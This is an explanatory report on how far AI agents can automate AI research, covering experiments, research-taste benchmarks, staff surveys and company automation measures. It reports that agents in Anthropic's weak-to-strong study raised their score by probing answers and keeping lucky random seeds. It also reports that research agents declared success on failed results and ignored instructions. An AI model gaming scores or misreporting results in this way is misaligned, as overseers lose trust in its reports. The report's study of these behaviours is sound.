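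Agents also spend much effort on ordinary problems. *EvoMaster* (2026) describes an agent assigned to post-train a 4-billion-parameter model to answer graduate-level science questions. The model's first version scored zero. The agent changed the format of the training examples, trained again and chose the best saved version, which got 30% of the questions right, compared with 25% expected from guessing. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports an average score of 37.8 on the same set of post-training tasks when training a 1.7-billion-parameter model, compared with 35.0 for the best earlier system.

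### When a score stops being useful

Shi and colleagues worked at a scale where each trial is expensive. In each round, eight identical agents started from the same human-written code. One ran it unaltered, and the other seven each tried a different change. Another agent then compared the results and wrote instructions for the next round. An earlier version had separate agents for data, training and evaluation, like a human team, but it failed because errors built up as the agents passed unfinished work to one another.

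The final model scored 0.86 in a public contest run by NVIDIA, placing eighth among roughly 4,000 entries. The best human entry scored 0.87.

In the third round, the agents raised their internal test score from 0.84 to 0.93, mostly by training on the equation puzzles that were hardest for the model. The contest score rose only from 0.84 to 0.85. The agents' next instructions were to stop trying to raise the internal score and look for changes that might lower it but improve the contest score. In the last round, the internal score fell to 0.89 and the contest score rose to 0.86.

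Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery about the research process. The agents showed good judgement in noticing that a test had stopped being useful, but people had written permanent rules telling the system to trust the contest score over its own score and to watch the gap between them. The agents followed that advice well but didn't work it out for themselves. They also saw the contest score after every round, so the final 0.86 isn't a fully independent test. The result comes from one run that nobody has repeated.

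### Picking the low apples

Each result above comes from a limited search, so it is hard to tell what a larger budget would achieve. In Si and colleagues' search, Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 levelled off early. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) offer an explanation in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, comparing an agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low branches. People can reach higher but take longer to pick each apple.

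Suppose people can speed up a program by 1% for every $2,500 of labour. An agent can find only eight improvements, each also worth 1%, but needs just $200 for each. For $1,600, the agent achieves what would have cost $20,000 in human labour. A second copy of the agent can't help, because the first has already made every improvement that either could find. With $40,000, people would reach a 16% speedup, while the agent would still be at 8%.

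This explains how an agent can beat an expert over a day but lose to the same expert over a month. It also means an agent does worse on code that other agents have already improved. Earlier human work on the code matters less if people make easy and hard improvements alike, and so leave the same proportion of easy ones behind. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a forum version of the same work, estimates from a very loose reading of the evidence that agents in March 2026 could contribute the equivalent of about a month of professional effort on an optimisation problem before they stop making progress.

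In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure of this idea called an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and the agent would make equal progress. The agent would make more progress than people on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. In METR's example, the horizon is $20,000. The budget includes the cost of experiments as well as tokens and wages, so an agent that uses a lot of chips doesn't look cheaper than it is.

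METR tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun. Two experienced contributors estimated that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500. METR then spent more than $10,000 running agents, starting from a record set in March 2026. The agents' horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found only changes whose apparent gains were due to chance and disappeared on retesting. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements, but a horizon of $3,000 corresponds to a speed-up of only about 1.2%, which would take about 20 hours of human work.

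That is far less than the month suggested a few months earlier. One possible reason is that agents had already helped with some of the records, so some of the easy improvements had already been made. METR also thinks its set-up was wasteful, since experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, but it doubts that a better set-up would have raised the largest speed-up much. Yang and Cao (2026), in *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research*, found that how agents organise their search can greatly affect how soon they find good solutions. The human figure is also very uncertain, because it is based on two interviews and a rough check by a language model.

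The contest's history is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. METR (2026) classified the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to under 90 seconds. Four are credited to an AI agent and a person, and none of those contains what METR considers a deep idea. But recent records set by people alone are similar, and the successful entries don't show how much compute the agents used or how often they failed. One agent did find that the software had been ignoring a setting for months, which people had missed.

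If the apple-picking model is right, each new AI model gives a one-time gain, as a taller robot reaches a few more branches, and running the same model for longer adds little. A feedback loop would depend on how many more improvements each generation can find, and companies would have to train a new model to get the next set. METR's test does not cover people working with an agent, who might do better than either alone.

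### What would close the loop

The experiments in the table show that agents can find better ways to train a model, but none of the improved models did the research that improved them. Xu and colleagues' models were test subjects with at most 14 billion parameters. Chi and colleagues' agents ran on models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, but they worked on much smaller ones. Shi and colleagues don't name the model behind their agents, but every round began from the same starting point, so no agent became more capable from the training it had done.

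Si and colleagues came closest in a separate experiment. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B, the model that wrote the research ideas, and rewarded it according to how well its ideas worked. The model they improved was therefore doing part of the research itself, namely generating ideas. Its average idea got better, but its best idea did not. The model had learned to repeat a few simple suggestions that were easy to carry out. The training rewarded better ideas on average, but research gains more from one excellent idea than from many decent ones.

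For agents' discoveries to feed back fully into the capacity to do AI research, methods they find on small models have to work on large ones. Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters, made this transition. A person first developed it for the NanoGPT speedrun, and it was later used to train large models including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. In April 2026, however, Anthropic found that its agents' method for supervising a stronger model didn't carry over cleanly to production models.

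A company would need to train two versions of its research model with the same compute, one using the agents' method and one using the old method, and give both the same research problems and budget. If the first version found better improvements, the agents' work would have made the model better at AI research. Repeating the experiment would show whether the gains grow or shrink. Shi and colleagues' system has already run the post-training of Nemotron models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters, though they had no human result for comparison. A practical first step would be to give such a model the agents' job in the next campaign.

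AI companies probably already have a loose feedback loop through training data. They train new models partly on text, grades and tasks that older models produced, and the new models then help with research. No published experiment isolates how much of the new models' research ability comes from that data.

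## Tests of whether better models make better research decisions

Researchers have begun to test directly whether newer models are better at choosing and interpreting experiments. They ask models to make decisions that arise in research, then compare the models' choices with people's choices, experimental results or expert opinion. How much a test shows about research taste depends on how much people had already decided before the model took over.

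### The next step after a detour

Anthropic built a test from sessions between January and March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that led the work astray before it got back on track. Anthropic gave various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked them what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

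Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher could have done better, so these figures do not show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the company's researchers. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If the model won 64% of the time on all decisions of the first kind and 20% on all decisions of the second, it would beat the researchers overall only if more than two thirds of their decisions were of the first kind.

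The judge's access to the outcome also affects the result, because it was comparing the researcher's known mistake with the model's untested suggestion. Hindsight probably makes detours look worse and strong moves look better, which would widen the gap between the two results. The judge may also favor suggestions that resemble its own. Anthropic used the second set of moments to check for this, and the 20% figure rules out a judge that nearly always favors Claude's suggestions, but not one with a milder bias.

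The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because both models were tested on the same moments. With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The rise is still some evidence that newer models are better at deciding what to try next, at least when a person has chosen the problem and gathered the evidence so far.

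### Predicting which idea will work

Earlier studies asked people to rate ideas that models had written, but an idea's appeal on paper was evidently a poor guide to its value. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language, wrote or reviewed research ideas. The reviewers didn't know which ideas came from a language model, and they rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts'. In a 2025 follow-up, the same group had researchers carry out a sample of the model's and the experts' ideas, which took about 100 hours per idea. When reviewers saw the finished projects, ratings fell further for the model's ideas than for the experts'.

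A more objective test is to ask a model which of two ideas will perform better, then check its answer against experiments. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) took pairs of competing methods from conference papers and counted the one that had won on more benchmarks as the better idea. People had already thought of both ideas, chosen the benchmarks and run the experiments.

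Ordinary frontier models of the time did about as well as guessing. GPT-4.1's accuracy on 1,585 pairs rose from 52% to 77% after training on the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs, with help from a program that searched earlier papers. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, improved only from 45% to 54% with the same training. The better model therefore seems to have learned more from the same outcomes, although its original training data also included more recent research.

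Wen and colleagues compared the trained system with 25 NLP researchers on 45 pairs, with five researchers judging each pair. The system got 29 right, while the researchers' majority vote got 22, which is no better than chance. Counting only the best researcher on each topic, selected using the answers, raised the human score to 27. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each pair and couldn't run experiments, so the comparison measures their quick intuition more than their research skill.

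Published papers may contain patterns that help a model guess which idea worked better, such as a tendency for the newer method to win. Wen and colleagues found that the system was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea was better. They also tested the system on 33 pairs of ideas from unpublished projects, including ideas written by AI, and it got 21 right. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so this is encouraging but weak evidence that the skill extends to new ideas.

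Training on outcomes may matter more than model size. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained for this task match or beat frontier models. It does not show how much they would help someone choosing projects.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, came closer to that situation. They gathered 2,653 records of experiments on training and running AI models, which had used about 172,000 hours of chip time. Claude Opus 5 had to predict how much each proposed change would help before seeing the result. They scored its predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted ranking matches the true one perfectly and 0 when the two are unrelated.

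Across five kinds of experiment, Opus 5 averaged 0.51 using only its general knowledge and 0.77 when it could also read records of earlier experiments of the same kind. Records from other projects also helped, but less. One proposal was a variant of the Muon training method. Similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere, so a simple statistical method predicted an improvement. But this project already used Muon, and Opus 5 correctly predicted that the variant would make the model worse, and was almost exactly right about how much worse.

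Better predictions led to better choices of experiment. On a small language model, an AI system that started with relevant records achieved a 16% larger final improvement than one that started without them. Both could run only 24 experiments, so the comparison is close to a direct measurement of researcher quality.

The gain came from the records of earlier experiments rather than from a better model. On one set of experiments, 13 language models scored between −0.36 and 0.62 without records, and between 0.64 and 0.90 with them, so the weakest model with records did better than the strongest without. Making a model reason for much longer raised its score only from 0.61 to 0.65. Good predictions about experiments apparently depend a great deal on having seen similar ones, which supports the view that running more experiments can also improve taste. A company with a large private archive of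 results could therefore improve its AI researchers' choices without training a new model.

### Nine agents with a score to raise

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes Anthropic's April 2026 study of a weak model supervising a stronger one. The Claude agents in this study had to invent methods as well as choose between them. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer.

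Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if trained on correct answers. A method that gets the strong model to 70% closes half of the gap. Closing 23% of the gap, as the two researchers did, would mean about 65% accuracy, and the agents' 97% would mean just over 79%.

Those figures come from an uneven comparison. The researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, with access to the researchers' code from the start. The copies could post findings to a shared forum and submit an unlimited number of answers for scoring.

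Wen and colleagues set the problem, the models, the data and the score, and gave each agent a different direction to explore. When they left out the directions, the agents soon settled on the same few approaches, made slower progress and ended with a lower score. The agents were thus poor at spreading the work across different ideas on their own. However, the directions were vague, and the agents succeeded with several that the researchers had expected to fail.

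Within a research direction, the agents made sensible choices about what to test. They got better results when they could decide how to proceed than when they had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and training. When they could decide, they tended to check a doubtful assumption with a quick experiment before starting a full training run.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Some worked out the correct answers by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Others tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Because the agents could check their score an unlimited number of times, the 97% partly measures how well they adapted to one particular test.

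The methods' performance on new problems is therefore more important. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming tasks after some changes to its settings, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. Wen and colleagues then took a method that had closed 78% of the original gap and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production software. The improvement was half a point, which could easily be chance. They suspect they set the method up badly, since they tried only one simple way of getting the larger model's opinion.

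In a follow-up, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for deception and other bad behaviour. For deception, the best method still worked on a model 4.5 times as large and did better than ideas from experienced researchers. Again, though, people had decided what to measure.

### Research without a score

Much research has no score to measure progress along the way. Trehan and Chopra (2026) tested how far language models could take such a project, from idea to finished paper, in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed and planned the work, and Claude wrote the code and drafted the papers. People chose the field, and they decided which ideas to pursue after consulting the researchers whose papers had inspired those ideas.

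Three of the four projects failed. The fourth produced a paper explaining why a plausible way of detecting attempts to bypass a model's safety training does not work. The paper was accepted at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required the first author to be an AI system and accepted 48 of 254 submissions.

Some of the failures came from poor coding or lost context, but others were errors of scientific judgement. The models kept testing a hypothesis even though their baseline performed 95% below its published level, which made the comparison meaningless. They planned to train one system on a fixed set of recordings, although it has to learn by interacting with its surroundings. They also declared success when the results plainly showed failure.

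The models in those projects are now old. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran a similar but more demanding test, which they call a "shadow evaluation", with Claude Opus 4.8. They took the central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model and further money for chips. Each paper's researchers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

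The agents wrote papers on two questions. The first was whether researchers could control a language model's personality traits by changing its parameters. The second was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become unreliable because the data have changed. The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Before the test, nine of eleven colleagues had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The agents' first hypotheses were also reasonable, and resembled those of the original researchers.

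Problems began when those hypotheses ran into difficulty. The agent working on tables considered six approaches, tested them mainly on artificial changes to the data, and rejected them all within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left. It then concluded that no such detector could exist and spent the rest of the project on a paper arguing this. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since the failure of a few methods is weak evidence that all the others would fail.

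A calculation shows why giving up so early is a mistake. Suppose an idea has a 30% chance of being right, and a small experiment would detect a real effect half the time and report an effect 5% of the time when there is none. If the experiment finds nothing, the idea still has about an 18% chance of being right, so it may well deserve a better test. If the experiment could instead detect 90% of real effects, finding nothing would cut that chance to about 4%, which is a much better reason to move on.

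The agent working on personality had planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours. When the first quickly showed signs of success, the agent dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. It chose five traits by hand, such as formality and cheerfulness, and measured them partly by counting typical words. The reviewer, David Africa, pointed out that a model trained on text full of such words might use more of them without changing in any deeper way. He observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

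Both agents had access to AI reviewers, which identified many of the same faults. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, but never started again with a different approach. The reviews mixed serious criticisms with many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. Kirgis and colleagues warn that these results don't show that models can recognise good research before they can produce it, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

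Both agents also finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although their work did not meet their own standard. They ignored instructions about how long to explore and exceeded the conference's page limit. Some of these are failures of memory or attention rather than taste. The researchers disagree about whether the central problem was a lack of creativity or an inability to let go of an early conclusion.

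In a second run of the question about tables, GPT-5.6 Sol used OpenAI's coding tool and spent the $3,000 in about two days. It found a more realistic dataset but made most of the same mistakes, so the failures were probably not specific to Opus 4.8 or its software.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the organisers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they acknowledge. No human researcher attempted the same questions in six days, so a good one might also have failed. However, the reviewers mainly criticised the choice of data and the reasoning, which more time might not have improved.

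### Scored and unscored decisions

The tests differ most in what people had decided beforehand and how anyone could tell whether a decision was good.

| Test | What the models decided | What people fixed | What judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, next step | What to try next | The problem and the work so far | A Claude model that knew how the session ended |
| Wen and colleagues, pairs of ideas | Which of two ideas works better | Both ideas and the benchmarks | Published experiments |
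| Wang and colleagues, choice of experiments | Which changes are worth testing | The starting model and the measure of success | Measured improvement |
| Wen and colleagues, weak-to-strong | Methods and experiments | Problem, data, score and rough directions | Automatic score |
| Trehan and Chopra | Hypotheses, experiments and analysis | The field and which ideas to pursue | Human and AI reviewers |
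| Kirgis and colleagues | Approach, evidence and when to stop | The research question and the budget | The original researchers |

Models did best when they could check their conclusions with an experiment or an automatic score. In the weak-to-strong study, relying on quick, small experiments saved the agents from wasting long training runs. A wrong conclusion did little harm there because each run took under two hours and the score soon showed which methods were ahead. The same habit could do harm in the shadow evaluations, where nothing corrected an agent that rejected a good idea after a poor test.

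Humans chose the research question in nearly all of these tests, so the results don't quite support the claim, often made, that the models' remaining weakness is choosing the question. The agents in the shadow evaluations had a good question and sensible first ideas, but they went wrong in deciding what evidence would answer the question and when to change course.

*IdeaTaste* (2026), a benchmark that compares models' proposals with research that people later published, supports the same conclusion. The proposals matched much of a field's general direction but seldom its researchers' specific approaches. Matching published work is an imperfect measure of taste because researchers may have missed good ideas, but the proposals that departed from human research tended to be weaker. *IdeaTaste* concludes that models have more trouble deciding how to pursue a topic than choosing one.

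Knowing which topics a field considers promising is easier than deciding which one deserves a large budget. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) gave eight models the context of existing research and asked them to choose a direction to pursue next. Their choices differed from the original researchers' in ways that recurred across models. This shows a consistent preference, but not whether following it would have led to better research.

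*rTaste* (2026) breaks the decision into smaller parts. An agent reads a new paper, proposes five inexpensive follow-up experiments, predicts whether each will succeed, and ranks them. An experiment is useful only if its result is not obvious in advance and the agent's prediction is accurate enough to act on. This tests both whether a model can find something worth learning and whether it can forecast results, and other people can check its answers by running the experiments.

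### Does progress need good taste?

Claude's weakness in research taste may matter little if, as Anthropic argues, most AI progress comes from scaling systems up and fixing what breaks. In that case, people could concentrate on setting the direction while Claude does everything else, even if it never develops good taste.

If setting the direction of research takes 5% of researchers' time and Claude does the other 95% almost instantly, each researcher could direct up to 20 times as much work, provided there were enough chips. But a better coding model would then add almost no further speed-up, since the researchers would already spend all their time on direction. The gain would level off unless models also made the remaining decisions faster or better, or each experiment needed less compute, although Anthropic says that even this cautious case implies compounding acceleration.

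Incremental work also requires judgement, such as deciding which explanation for a failed training run to test first, or whether a small improvement is real. Anthropic's next-step test measures this kind of decision. The company's argument is therefore better read as a claim that progress depends more on many modest decisions, which models are learning to make, than on a few brilliant ones.

The history of algorithms is a reason to doubt even that. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that two changes, one of them the Transformer, produced most of the efficiency gain up to 2023, a field that had made only thousands of small improvements to older networks would have missed most of that gain. But the benefits of both changes grew with model size, and building larger models is the sort of incremental work Anthropic has in mind.

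Wen and colleagues suggest instead that AI researchers may need diverse ideas more than taste. If a method is judged only by whether it works, a team can try many different ideas and keep the ones that work, and an elegant idea may do worse than a simple one.

Whether it is practical to test every idea instead of selecting the most promising depends on the cost of a test. Suppose one idea in 20 works, but one in 10 works among those chosen by a researcher with good taste. Good taste then saves 10 tests for every success. If a test costs $20, this saves $200, and it may be simpler to test everything. If each test needs a $100,000 training run, it saves $1 million. Taste should matter least for kernels and small models, and most for changes that researchers can judge only on large models.

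Faster AI workers also make choosing between ideas more of a bottleneck, because they produce more of them. Anthropic reports that its staff now have far more new ideas and projects than they can pursue. Wang and colleagues likewise start from the observation that research agents can propose experiments faster than anyone can run them.

Taste could be another skill that models lack for a while and then acquire, as Anthropic suggests happened with explaining jokes. The improvement on the next-step test fits this view, as does a pilot for the shadow evaluations in which Opus 4.8 did worse without extended reasoning. But the pattern in *IdeaTaste* persisted in newer models, and GPT-5.6 Sol repeated most of Opus 4.8's mistakes.

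Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. Tracking progress over time this way will be hard, because a question stops being a fair test once its answer is public. The paper on personality traits has already appeared, so later models will need new questions, and the organisers will have to judge whether these are as difficult as the old ones.

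## Staff surveys and company-wide measures of AI's contribution

AI companies also ask their staff how much AI helps them, count the code it writes and estimate how much of their research it leads. These measures cover all five routes at once, so they come closer than any single test to measuring AI's total effect on research. But they can't show which route produced that effect. Most of these measures come from the companies themselves.

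### What staff say about their own output

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The earlier estimate of 9% more research effort per ECI point relied on a fourfold uplift of this kind.

The condition about projects matters because AI also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic probably wouldn't have given someone four years to do it, so counting it as four years of output would greatly exaggerate the uplift.

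Anthropic expects that the true uplift in March was somewhat less than fourfold. METR's survey of technical workers (Cunningham et al., May 2026) found smaller self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Both surveys could be accurate, since Anthropic's researchers had one of the best models available and probably know how to use it better than most people.

Still, people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly decided whether 16 experienced open-source developers could use AI on each of 246 tasks. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had cut their working time by about 20%, but it had added 19%. They had overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made an error of the same size, their true uplift would be about 2.7.

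The tools in that trial are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's models. People may still misjudge how much time AI saves them, because they easily notice the typing they avoided and forget the time they spent writing instructions, waiting and correcting mistakes. They also have to imagine how long the work would have taken without AI, which gets harder once they no longer work that way. One Anthropic employee, for example, had not written any code for about five months.

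METR had trouble repeating the trial with newer tools because many developers were unwilling to do some tasks without AI. They probably withheld the tasks where AI helped most, so the new results were likely to understate its benefit.

The design of a survey matters too. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that the risk from its models automating research was very low. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the company's conclusion, but based on other evidence. The March poll had a reasonable sample size, but it still asked respondents for a figure they had no way of checking.

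### Code written by AI

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Chan and colleagues cite 50% as AI's share of new code at Google, and Google has since reported 75%.

AI's share of a company's code doesn't show whether the company produces more code than before. If people write a fifth as much as they used to and AI makes up the difference, AI's share is 80% and the total hasn't changed. If people still write as much as they used to, an 80% share means the total has risen fivefold.

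Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because lines of code measure only quantity. A long, repetitive program counts for more than a short one that does the same job, and an engineer who simplifies a program may reduce the count. Anthropic doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write, though, so they have little reason to inflate it.

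There is also some evidence about quality. Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. Another Claude model judged these sessions, though, and the mix of tasks can change from month to month. Many of Anthropic's staff also think that Claude's code was worse than human-written code in late 2025 and is now about as good. Good code doesn't guarantee good research, because a training script can work perfectly and still test an idea that isn't worth testing.

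OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach still adds a full day to the total.

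OpenAI also gives some idea of what AI workers cost. Its median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000. These figures imply an average of at least $940 a day, or about $235,000 over 250 working days, which is as much as a good salary. But 2,000 researchers at that rate would use $470 million a year, less than a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. AI workers' share of research spending remains uncertain because the average could be far above this minimum and OpenAI's own costs are presumably below its prices.

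Researchers at OpenAI also ask one another for help less often. Several teams that held office hours for people with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team ended its sessions. Posts in a main support channel fell too, and OpenAI knows of no other channel run by people that took over the questions. Agents apparently now solve many problems that researchers once took to a colleague, which speeds up the work. This evidence doesn't depend on researchers' estimates of their own productivity.

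### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model listed the meaningful decisions in each session, classed each one as planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) or execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run), and attributed it to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions.

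Planning in this sense is fairly close to research taste, so the result fits Anthropic's view that Claude is better at carrying out experiments than at choosing them. But the sessions came from about 235,000 users in many occupations, including law and management, and most of these users were presumably not AI researchers. The study also gives every decision the same weight, so choosing which of two small changes to make first counts as much as abandoning a month's work.

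More knowledgeable users also succeeded more often. Sessions with apparent novices reached verified success, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate or better. The comparison adjusts for the type of work and its estimated value, though experts may still have brought easier problems. If AI research follows the same pattern, Claude currently makes human judgement more productive instead of replacing it. However, experts did only slightly better than intermediate users, so these tasks may seldom have needed outstanding judgement.

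OpenAI sorted its agents' tokens into six stages of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Token use grew in every stage between January and August 2026, notably in technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of the total.

Token counts are a poor measure of decisions, because a program can take thousands of tokens to write, while deciding not to write it takes only a few. The small fraction of tokens used for planning is therefore weak evidence that people make the important choices. OpenAI says separately that people do make these choices, and that they still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

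### An automation index and a research intern

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype "R&D Automation Index", which estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude performs. The index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper levels:

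- At AL3, AI performs large parts of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, AI "leads": it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- At AL5, AI identifies a problem, works out what to do, tests a solution and deploys it with no human involvement.

By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. "Leads" therefore means less here than in ordinary speech, because a person still supplies the task and supervises the work.

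Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings. It plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

The index measures autonomy, which can rise without research getting any faster. Suppose a company has 100 tasks, one of which AI leads. If it then has AI lead 34 small extra tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, AI leads 35 of 134 tasks, or 26%, but the other 99 take as long as before. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August, so it could easily have added work of this kind. The rise probably reflects much more than such extra tasks, but the percentage alone isn't enough to tell how much more.

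OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate and allows people to help. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

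Naam draws a less favourable conclusion from the same data. OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimates that they could succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. He also estimates that July's results were similar to the average since January. He would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol to manage tasks of about four hours, based on public benchmarks.

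OpenAI reports that success rates generally rose between January and July. This and Naam's estimate could both be right if the agents improved mainly at tasks where people also helped. Researchers may have handed over harder problems as the agents got better, which would hold down the success rate for tasks of a given length. Some interventions may also have been unrelated to the agent's ability, as when a researcher has a better idea halfway through. Naam's estimate is therefore stronger evidence that agents still need supervision than that they have stopped improving.

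### From faster staff to faster progress

None of the measures so far shows directly how fast AI itself is improving.

| Measure | Result | What it counts | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff poll | About 4 times | Output | The staff themselves |
| METR's survey of technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times | Productivity | The workers themselves |
| Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code | Over 80% | Share of output | Anthropic, from its records |
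| Code merged per engineer at Anthropic | 8 times | Quantity of output | Anthropic, from its records |
| Claude Code sessions | People make 70% of planning decisions | Division of decisions | An AI model |
| R&D Automation Index | Claude leads 26% | Autonomy | Anthropic's models |
| OpenAI's research intern | Goal reached | Ability to complete set tasks | OpenAI |

Anthropic believes that a fourfold uplift in staff productivity makes AI progress less than four times as fast. According to Naam, Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, a report published with the model, estimates that doubling overall progress this way would take an uplift roughly ten times as large. If a 40-fold uplift doubles progress, and each doubling of uplift speeds up progress by the same factor, then a fourfold uplift makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

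The rest of the uplift is lost partly because experiments need chips, however quickly someone writes the code. People also tend to try their best ideas first, so the extra ones are worth less, and work that AI doesn't speed up takes a growing share of the time. Anthropic describes its bottleneck in human code review as a case of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

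In OpenAI's figures, the gain shrinks from stage to stage. Tokens per researcher rose 124-fold, code per engineer about sevenfold, and experiments 1.6-fold. Even the rise in experiments may be partly due to the company's growing supply of compute.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had still not produced a sustained doubling of its progress. Two months later, however, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to the journalists Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR had interviewed Anthropic's staff and analysed internal data that the company provided over about 11 weeks. The company appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

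METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, and guessed that much of it came from AI's help. More staff and more experiment compute presumably contributed to progress too, but Anthropic had been adding both for years, so they could probably explain the doubling only if they had grown much faster than before. An unusually good human discovery is another possible explanation.

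The finding covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and METR warns that progress on messier work may not have sped up. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make its recent progress look faster by comparison. METR's researchers disagreed with each other about some of this. METR accepts no payment for its work, but AI companies give it free tokens and access to their models.

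Outsiders can't easily check the result, because Anthropic redacted a good deal of the report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the company's research. He says METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

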